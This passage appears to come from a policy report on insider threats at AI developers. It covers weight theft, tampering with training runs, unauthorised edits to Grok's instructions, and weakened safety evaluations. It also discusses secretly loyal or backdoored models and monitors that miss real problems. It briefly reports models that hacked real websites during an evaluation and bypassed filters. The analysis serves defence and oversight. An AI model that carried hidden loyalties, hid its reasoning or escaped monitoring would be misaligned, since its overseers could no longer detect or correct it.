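Other features need no state power. A company can review its logs without waiting for an allegation, keep warnings about a person in one place, give staff several places to report concerns, and take someone off sensitive work on full pay while it investigates. The hearing before someone outside the site's management is harder to copy. To suspend its own head of research on a weak suspicion, a company would need an equivalent, such as a committee of independent directors or an outside arbitrator, whom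 neither the suspect nor the suspect's rivals could choose.

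## Misused access at Google, ByteDance and xAI

Unlike the FBI in Hanssen's time, Google had software and analysts regularly checking its logs for suspicious behaviour. Google still took 19 months to discover that a software engineer, Linwei Ding, had been copying secrets about its AI chips and data centres. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern it accused of disrupting the training of AI models. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice said someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission.

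| Case | Person and access | Who noticed | Time from first act to detection | Known internal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Mid-level engineer, authorised to read chip and data-centre documents | Monitoring staff saw a late upload; an outside tip exposed the rest | 18 months to the first alert, 19 to full discovery | None |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Doctoral intern working on model training | Colleagues, by their own anonymous account | Three months at most | Probably, but ByteDance gave no details |
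| xAI, February 2025 | Recently hired employee who could edit Grok's instructions | Users | Undisclosed, probably days | None |
| xAI, May 2025 | Someone xAI did not name | Users | Hours | None |

None of the three people whose positions are known was an executive. The rank of the fourth is unknown.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains large models. His job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the hardware, the software that runs it and the models. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began uploading such material to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. During that time he agreed to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, without telling Google about either.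 Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The charges covered trade secrets about chips, networking and data-centre software, but not model weights.

Google's monitoring software missed the uploads partly because Ding copied the documents in a way that removed signs of where they came from. The volume of file transfers was also large. The Wire China, which reported on the trial, says one of Google's systems records six million uploads and downloads a day. If it flagged only one in 100,000 of those (an invented rate), investigators would have 60 alerts to review each day.

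Google did notice when Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. Some contained information about employees, so investigators worried that he might be planning to leave and poach colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and the investigator closed the case.

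Ding was in China at the time, raising money for his company, and Google should have known this from his laptop's network address, according to The Wire China. The investigator could also have searched his earlier uploads, which Google found within about a day when it looked three weeks later. Searching the history of one person already under suspicion is far less work than searching everyone's. The interview also warned Ding. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which means he did it after promising he had no copies left.

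While Ding was away, an intern swiped his badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work. The indictment gives a mismatch between an employee's badge and network locations as an example of what Google's alerts should catch, but nobody at Google acted on this one. The intern told the court that Ding had not mentioned raising money in China, and that colleagues often swiped badges for each other after Google tightened its office attendance rules. Ding was not an executive, but he was senior to the intern, and she had an innocent explanation for his odd request.

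In late December someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, exposed Ding by telling the company that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within about an hour but did not lock his laptop until the next morning, after he had entered the office on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from the laptop. The deletions did little damage, because Google's logs recorded them and the FBI found copies of the files in his personal accounts. But a suspect with more control over the logs could have hidden more of the evidence in those hours, so locking everything at once would have been safer.

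Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, about a week after the tip. The FBI searched Ding's home the next day, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing. If Google had taken the 30 days a bank has to file a suspicious activity report, Ding would have left before the referral.

### The verdict and the sentence

At his trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes for his career. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the alleged secrets to anyone, and a defence expert doubted that anybody could rebuild Google's system from them. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

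According to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese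 entities tied to him.

The defence's point about rebuilding the system is somewhat persuasive for design documents, which are of little use without engineers, chips and money. It would be much less persuasive for model weights, which a thief with enough computing power could use straight away. If a company took 19 months to discover a theft of weights, it would probably be too late to limit the harm.

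### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance alleges that Tian Keyu, then a doctoral student and an intern in its commercial technology team, tampered with code in a model training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy about how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance dismissed him in August.

ByteDance has not explained how it traced the fault to Tian. The most detailed account is an anonymous page posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2024 by people who said they were colleagues whose work he had damaged. They wrote that training runs kept failing or giving results that nobody could reproduce, and that Tian attended the meetings where they tried to find out why, then changed his interference in response to what he heard. They said he was eventually identified from logs and other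 records. Nobody has tested these claims in public, and Tian reportedly denied responsibility and blamed someone else. If the claims are true, Tian sat in on the inquiry into his own conduct, as Hanes did at Heartland's board meeting. But Tian had no authority over his colleagues and could not stop them from investigating.

The dismissal became public only in October, about two months later, when the story spread on Chinese social media. ByteDance then confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with model training (Fortune, 2024). It denied rumours that the damage ran to tens of millions and said that its official projects were unaffected, according to Quinn in *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*. In November it sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Such a large claim against an intern is unusual in China,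 according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). No judgment seems to have become public.

Calling Tian an intern is slightly misleading. While the lawsuit was pending, his paper on image generation won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*. He was its first author and had written it with colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University. A gifted student at an AI developer can have the kind of access to training systems that a bank would give only to senior staff, so a security programme that sorts people by job title would overlook some of those who could do the most harm.

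### The changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot receives standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, before any message from the user. Changing these instructions can change the chatbot's answers to millions of people within minutes, without retraining.

In February 2025 users got Grok to display its instructions and found one to ignore sources that said Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had joined from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said the employee had meant to help but had not asked anyone, and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. If his account is right, the employee concealed nothing and probably did not see the change as wrong. xAI was more at fault for letting one new employee change Grok's answers to the public about the company's owner.

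On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed the same day. Late on 15 May xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 am on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It said the person had bypassed the company's review of such changes. xAI did not name the person, give their rank or say whether it had punished anyone.

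Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, and many users suspected him, but no public evidence links him to the change. Outsiders had only xAI's word that it was unauthorised. This is a general problem with senior insiders at companies that one person controls. Staff may reasonably regard a change the owner orders as authorised, however badly it misleads the public, and if the company later calls it unauthorised, nobody outside can check.

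xAI made three promises in May: it would publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It kept the first promptly, by posting the instructions on GitHub. This proved useful in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic material. Journalists could see that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that it then removed the line.

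However, xAI said that an update had brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid to offend politically correct people. Those instructions apparently weren't in the published file, so its readers would not have known everything Grok was being told. The update was also live for 16 hours, even though xAI said it saw the bad responses that morning. Either the monitoring team was slow to notice or it could not stop the chatbot quickly. xAI did not say that anyone had bypassed the promised review in July. A reviewer may have approved the update without realising what it would do, but xAI has released too little information to show whether the review works.

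### No public case of a senior leader misusing model weights

There is no publicly proven case of a senior leader at an AI developer misusing model weights. As far as anyone knows, the two best-known leaks of weights did not come from senior staff either. Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in 2023 after the company gave copies to outside researchers, and in 2024 the French developer Mistral blamed a leak on a customer's employee.

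The closest case involving a senior person is older and concerns self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in Google's self-driving programme, downloaded thousands of files from an internal server before leaving in 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. As with Ding, an outsider revealed what was going on. About a year after the downloads, a supplier accidentally copied Google into an email showing a circuit board much like Google's own, which strengthened the company's suspicions. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the US Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

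The invented numbers at the start gave a 12% chance that a senior insider's misuse leads to any action. If companies make public a quarter of the cases that lead to action, 3% of all cases become known. If ten senior insiders had misused their access, there would then be a 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, chance that the public had heard of none of them. With a hundred such insiders, the chance falls to about 5%. On these assumptions, the lack of newer public cases is good evidence that misuse is not rampant, but it does little to show whether there have been ten cases or none.

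An estimate of a quarter may be too high. Google went to the FBI, but ByteDance confirmed its case only after rumours spread, and xAI explained its two incidents only after users had complained. Companies have obvious reasons to settle such matters quietly, and until the recent laws on incident reporting, AI developers had no duty comparable to a bank's general duty to report its own officers.

The known cases are also the kinds that tend to be discovered. Grok's odd answers appeared in public, ByteDance's training runs reportedly failed, and Ding advertised himself to investors. An executive who quietly copied weights or suppressed a safety evaluation might leave no such trace, and the same is true of someone who tampered with a training run more subtly than ByteDance's intern allegedly did. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report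 of an American intelligence research programme, describes hidden backdoors that stay dormant in normal testing until a particular trigger appears. It describes traditional ways of finding them as computationally infeasible for today's large language models. Models can also pick up similar weaknesses from their training data by accident, so even someone who found a backdoor might not be able to prove that anybody had planted it.

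The true number may be low, because few people hold senior posts at the leading developers, journalists watch them closely, and staff often move between rivals and talk. A chief executive can also get much of what they want by ordering it rather than stealing it. But Levandowski was also one of a few senior people whom journalists watched closely, and Google still needed a misdirected email to uncover the case. Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Regulators made Barclays report every year on whistleblowing cases against its senior managers. An AI developer could similarly tell an outside body how many inquiries it had opened into senior staff and how each one ended, without naming anybody.

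## Controls on the people who hold model weights, train models and test them

Senior staff at an AI developer have three kinds of authority that they could misuse to do great harm. They can copy model weights or let someone else copy them, decide what goes into a training run, and decide what a safety evaluation covers and who sees the results. A log of file transfers might reveal that someone stole the weights, but it would not show that an executive had quietly dropped a test. A company therefore needs a separate record of how each kind of authority is used, and someone to review those records whose job does not depend on the executives involved.

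### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sets out five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers; logs that nobody can edit |
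| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies, few people with access, several approvers, an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Logs protected by hardware; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone |

The plan first covers insiders at level 3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at level 2. RAND believed that nobody could yet reach level 5 in 2024.

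At level 3, a company keeps its weights in a few central places, and researchers work with them through software that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data they can take out. It suggests that at most 50 people work on the weights directly, on a network cut off from outside networks, and that at most 20 be allowed to make copies. Every full copy needs approval from several people, including an executive such as the chief information security officer. Two people must approve any change to the code that protects the weights, and nobody should be able to bypass this requirement alone.

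The cap on outgoing data limits how quickly someone could steal the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and a researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, copying everything would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might be nearly as useful, and recommends assuming that the weights are at most a tenth of their actual size. At a tenth of the size, the theft would still take more than eight years.

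A cap like this is useful against senior insiders because it doesn't rely on a subordinate to refuse them. But it works only if the insider can't raise it. Heartland's wire software had a daily limit, and staff exceeded it when the chief executive asked for more. The most important record is therefore the one that shows changes to the caps, the access list and the logging itself. The system should automatically send that record to someone the executives don't control, such as an independent director or an outside security firm.

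RAND's approval rule has the same weakness as Heartland's, since the other approvers may all be the executive's subordinates. RAND doesn't list a security team with the power to put security ahead of what other parts of the company want until level 4, but that power should be in place at level 3 to protect against senior insiders.

The experts disagreed most about how burdensome the controls would be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about whether caps on outgoing data work and how badly the caps would disrupt legitimate research. Giving fewer people access surely helps against theft in general, but it may help less against senior insiders, since a company that cuts its access list from 100 people to 20 will probably remove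 junior staff first.

RAND's plan covers only the theft of weights. It leaves out tampering with a model, misuse of a model on the company's own computers, and the theft of know-how. A sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers know-how. It identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain a developer's research methods. Many involve no hacking, because a researcher or executive can memorise an idea and take it elsewhere. The main remedy it proposes is compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what they need to know.

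Compartmentalisation makes theft harder, but it also reduces the number of people who could notice that something is wrong. With the invented numbers used at the start, the chance of at least one report was 66% with three independent witnesses and 30% with one. Executives also tend to have access to all the compartments. A company that divides up its secrets should therefore allow at least one person who doesn't report to the executives to look into every compartment.

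### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

Anthropic has been unusually open about the threats it cannot stop. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections, called ASL-3, that it adopted for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. That month Anthropic also narrowed the security standard by excluding all "sophisticated" insiders from the threats it covers. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

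The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading, because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. It covered anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, so even an unskilled engineer with the right permissions counted. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders, and therefore most of the people best placed to copy the weights.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still contained the exclusion. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that stopping such insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic published its next risk report in August. The blogger thezvi describes weight security as still at ASL-3 in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), so the gap probably remains.

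Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This applies once AI can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of expert researchers. The policy says it will probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following the recommendation alone, because a careful company that slowed down could lose ground to careless ones.

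That argument makes sense for expensive measures, such as pausing development of a model. It is less convincing for controls on a company's chief executive, who rarely needs to handle weights personally, so removing their ability to copy weights would hardly help a competitor.

Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by staff. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's offline monitoring does not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

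Existing monitoring looks mainly for models that misbehave, though it could also expose a person who told a model to do something harmful. thezvi reports that AI monitors read much of what internal users and models exchange, a second stage filters the alerts, and researchers examine about 50 records a week by hand. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Google faced the same trade-off between false alarms and missed problems with Linwei Ding, whose uploads were a tiny part of an enormous daily volume.

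An incident in spring 2026 suggests that people with much less authority than an executive can get past Anthropic's controls. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work, though nobody took any weights. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April, as Google had with Ding, and contained it within 90 minutes.

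OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published statements are harder to assess. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 safety framework as requiring safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". The passage they quote from Google DeepMind's framework of the same year is about models that might undermine human control, not malicious staff. An outsider cannot learn from either passage how many people can copy weights, or whether executives need anyone's permission. Anthropic may look weaker simply because it has admitted a gap, and these passages do not show that its two rivals have closed theirs.

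### Training runs and secret loyalties

Someone who controls a training run can misuse a model without stealing it, by changing how it behaves for everyone who uses it. The most worrying change is a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, trained into the model, to serve a particular person or group. The beneficiary could be a government, a company or one of the developer's own executives. The loyalty might affect the model's behaviour in only one situation, or it might lead the model to look for opportunities to help its beneficiary wherever it was working.

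People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that if AI systems did much of the work of soldiers and officials, a few people who controlled the systems might need far less help. A secretly loyal model would be especially dangerous because a government could install it without knowing whom it served.

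There is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately put a secret loyalty into a model in wide use. The closest public example may be an accident. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

In a 2026 laboratory experiment, Lamerton and Roger produced narrow loyalties in versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of open models. Auditors who could only question the models and read their answers could not reliably tell the altered models from ordinary ones. Screening the training data is not sufficient either, because data that looks harmless can pass on unwanted behaviour to a model.

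If a finished model is so hard to inspect, a company has to keep good records of how it was made. For each important training run, these should cover the code, the data, who asked for each change, who approved it and why. The company can also store a digital fingerprint of every file so that it can detect later alterations. RAND suggests similarly comparing the software that guards weights with a protected reference copy, and notes that companies could extend the method to protect a system against tampering.

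Senior people should go through the same checks as everyone else. In a 2026 research agenda on secret loyalties, researchers recommend that developers trust nobody's access to the training systems by default, including executives'. They also want internal audits to test whether a model favours particular people or organisations. One way is to give the model matched tasks in which only the beneficiary's name differs.

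Executives will seldom make the change themselves. They will ask an engineer to do it, so the log will show the engineer's name. Similarly, accountants at WorldCom made the ledger entries that the finance chief had decided on. The record should therefore name both the person who asked for a change and the person who made it, and engineers should be able to leave a private note if they doubt the reason they were given.

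Someone outside the training team should read these records. An internal auditor who reports to independent directors would be a good choice, helped by technical staff who can explain what a change does. Anthropic plans to have AI check whether its training matches the public document that describes how its models should behave. Such a document gives the auditor a definite standard to compare the records with, because it would never tell a model to serve the chief executive secretly. But an executive who could tamper with one model might also be able to tamper with the model that checks the records. A check by people, or by another company's AI, would reduce that risk.

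The staff time needed for checks depends mostly on how many runs they cover. As an invented example, suppose staff make 500 changes a week to the training of a major model, and a second person needs 20 minutes to review each. That is about 167 hours of work, or roughly four full-time reviewers. If executives and technical leads make 5% of the changes, ending their exemption accounts for only about eight of those hours. The delay would be more of a burden than the hours, since researchers try many ideas that come to nothing. A sensible company would closely review only the runs whose results it plans to release or use widely within the company.

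Some people doubt that the danger justifies even this. The laboratory examples are narrow, and nobody has shown that present methods can produce a broad loyalty. A training run also involves many people, any of whom might notice a problem and object. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misbehaviour as low, partly because the people able to engineer it probably wouldn't want a catastrophe. thezvi replies that someone could introduce a flaw for a smaller purpose and cause something much worse than they intended. That seems right, and training runs will involve fewer people as AI does more of the work.

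The better argument for checking training runs is that the checks also catch mistakes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies read it for signs of trouble. Rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes there can teach it to hide its reasons. Anthropic has accidentally rewarded or penalised this reasoning at least twice, affecting three of its models, according to Delaney and colleagues. Because this can happen by accident, a company can't easily tell when an insider does it deliberately. Good records of each run would help identify both accidents and deliberate misuse, so the case for keeping them doesn't depend on how likely a secret loyalty is.

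### Who can weaken a safety evaluation

An executive can make a dangerous model look safe without touching it. They can cut the time allowed for testing, drop the test that the model is most likely to fail, redefine what counts as a dangerous result, or keep a bad result from the board. (A disputed claim about whether a model needed a safety review was among the complaints about OpenAI's chief executive in 2023.)

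Outsiders can't tell from the length of testing alone whether someone cut it short. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release, whereas one outside evaluator had three weeks with GPT-5. These figures don't establish that testing time fell, because the first covers internal use and the second covers one outside evaluator's access. OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 itself for much longer than three weeks.

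A plan written before testing starts would help much more. It would list each test, the time it needs and the result that would stop a release. It would also give junior staff a moment to object, which airline first officers lacked when a captain left something out. If the plan lists 20 tests and the final report covers 19, a junior employee can ask about the missing one without accusing anyone. In a related recommendation, Delaney and colleagues say developers should explain why they leave out any kind of evidence, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

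Reinterpretation is harder to police, because companies have good reasons to revise their standards. Anthropic has reworded some of the thresholds at which a model counts as risky. thezvi expects developers to keep doing this whenever a model crosses a threshold in a way they consider harmless, and argues that they should keep to the old threshold more often. Under Anthropic's policy, the board must approve any change and the company must publish it, so critics can dispute the change as a policy decision. But an executive could also leave the standard as it is and quietly have staff read a result differently. The company needs to keep the raw results and every draft of the conclusions so that its records would expose this.

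At Anthropic, specialists draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether its assessment is good enough. They must send the report, with the colleagues' criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final version. Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously.

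These rules would make it hard for the two approvers to suppress a result that many people already knew about, but they are weaker if only a few people have seen it. The policy also requires that at least one recipient of a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer be a board member. Oddly, it has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, though one would be easy to add.

Internal auditors and outside evaluators can each find things the other would miss. An internal auditor can compare the plan with the raw results and question the people who ran the tests, as Cynthia Cooper's team did with WorldCom's ledger. The auditor can also confirm that the company released the version it tested. But auditors need to report to someone other than the suspect, and few are likely to know enough about AI to judge whether a test was any good.

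Outside evaluators can supply that judgement, and an executive can't fire them. But they depend on the company for access and see only the model and documents it gives them. If an executive gives them incomplete results, they may write a useless review in good faith. It would be safer for an internal auditor to supply the material and sign a statement that it is complete.

Anthropic's policy provides for both kinds of check, with limits. A third party reviews the company's compliance about once a year, but checks whether it followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were sound. Outside reviewers of the risk reports must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They receive almost everything and can publish their criticism. Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a model passes its threshold for automating AI research and the public version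 of the report leaves out something important. The trust can ask for one at any other time, but according to thezvi it did not for the August report.

Records also help only if somebody reads them. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. thezvi says the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests. Similarly, the FBI's database recorded Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name, but nobody was checking for them. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have been hiding anything, so someone trying to hide misuse might have gone unnoticed for even longer.

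Anthropic deserves credit for publishing mistakes like this one. It also disclosed that some of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had been missing for eleven months, and changed its February assessment of that risk from "very low" to "low". The two approvers had signed the original assessment without knowing about the gap. A board can therefore learn little from an executive's approval about whether anyone has checked the facts behind an assessment.

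### Reporting means, motive and opportunity

Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports one such case. Outsiders can't test these models, so Delaney and colleagues published a template in April 2026 for reporting the risks to regulators. It covers both models that misbehave on their own and people who misuse them. In each case, the developer should present evidence about means, motive and opportunity, and include the strongest arguments against its conclusions.

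An insider can use their own skills plus whatever the internal model adds. The developer should therefore compare that model with public ones on tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking and weapons development, and say whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. Anthropic's internal "Model 2" diagnosed 62.8% of a set of hard problems from the company's own research, compared with 50.3% for its Mythos 5, according to thezvi. This suggests that some employees have a noticeably better tool than the public does, although the problems do not measure the ability to cause harm.

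For motive, the template covers how the developer vets people for high-risk jobs, how often staff break security rules, and how many people its insider-risk process has flagged. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged people as reassuring if the vetting is thorough. A regulator should be wary of that, because a company that never looks for insider threats will also report zero. The FBI had no open inquiry into its own staff while Hanssen was spying. It would be more informative to know how many concerns colleagues raised, how many were about someone senior, and what happened next.

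Evidence on the opportunity for misuse is the most useful for controlling senior insiders. An AI developer should report who qualifies for each kind of access and roughly how many people have it, including access to the weights of powerful models it has retired. It should give a separate count of the people who can use versions without the normal safety filters. It should also describe its logs, any actions that need several approvers, and tests in which someone plays a malicious insider.

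Suppose a developer sends a regulator these invented figures:

| Access | People in April | People in July |
|---|---|---|
| Use the internal model | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Use a version without safety filters | 60 | 180 |
| Change the model by further training | 300 | 310 |
| Copy the weights | 18 | 41 |

The regulator should ask why three times as many people can now use the unfiltered version, and why the number who can copy the weights has risen above RAND's suggested limit of 20. The large number at the top matters less than either of these changes. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of the people who can copy the weights is willing has risen from 1.8% to 4%. Under the template, the developer should report within 14 days if a change like this undermines its argument that the model is safe to use internally. If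 nothing important has changed, a report every three months is enough.

The table would not show whether one of the 41 is the chief executive, or who can add another name. The template has no specific question about either. It includes a question about whether staff have a confidential channel if they think someone is targeting them, for example to coerce them, but none about who receives a complaint about an executive. A regulator could cover all of this with three more questions: which executives have access, who can override each control, and who outside management learns of it.

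Delaney and colleagues want developers to send the insider material to regulators in a confidential annex, though they think the material on misbehaving models is more suitable for a public summary. They argue that details of vetting, monitoring and access rules could guide a malicious employee. Companies rarely publish the results of tests in which hired hackers try to break in, for the same reason. This argument is convincing for a description of what triggers an alert, but much less convincing for the number of people who can copy weights. Publishing that number would help the public compare companies and would not help a thief much.

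Secrecy also gives little protection against senior insiders, who already know how the controls work and may approve the annex themselves. The annex's value therefore depends on the regulator having the staff to question what it receives, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. New laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice all deal with risks from internal use, but they leave developers much discretion over what to include. To get dependable figures, a regulator could ask an internal auditor to send the access counts directly from the system that grants access, so that no executive edits them first.

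## OpenAI, 2023: senior staff report the chief executive to the board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, after two of his most senior colleagues had complained that he misled staff and the board. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. Misleading the board would count as misuse only if he did it deliberately. Nobody alleged that he had stolen model weights or tampered with a model.

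OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its profit-making business, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. The directors were supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' returns. By autumn 2023 the board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people who did not work for the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

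Much of the public evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity's purpose.

### How the complaint reached the directors

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, apparently took her complaints about Altman's management to him first, in a document she wrote in September 2022, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). She wrote that constant panic and changing priorities were causing "chaos and churn", and asked him to raise concerns about her work with her directly. The dossier that later went to the directors accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" for her feedback, a claim that nobody has proved.

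Sutskever sat on the board, but so did Altman and Brockman. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's removal. He waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several members left the board for unrelated reasons.

Sutskever then took his concerns to Toner and the other two outside directors. One of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo, using screenshots mostly from Murati. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

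Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. Avoiding a tip-off was sensible, but a message that deletes itself is a poor way to deliver evidence that somebody may need to check months later. (Copies did survive, and Musk's lawyers questioned him about one.)

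Murati also spoke to the directors herself. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told them had materially advanced the board's own concerns.

### What the directors knew for themselves

Some of those concerns came from the directors' own experience. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about not being told beforehand. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis, but she and Toner agree on this point, which is probably the best-established of the complaints. It shows that Altman kept the board badly informed, but not that he meant to deceive it.

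The directors were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Altman testified more generally that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

### The joint safety board

The three most serious claims for an AI developer concern a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release. The evidence for them varies considerably.

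According to Hagey's account, which draws on insiders, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The safety board's records should show how many it approved, but neither company appears to have published them, and Altman does not seem to have responded to this specific claim.

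Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The test is fairly well established, since Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied it and then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The directors faulted Altman for not telling them about the test, but it is less clear how much he knew at the time. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model did not pose a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

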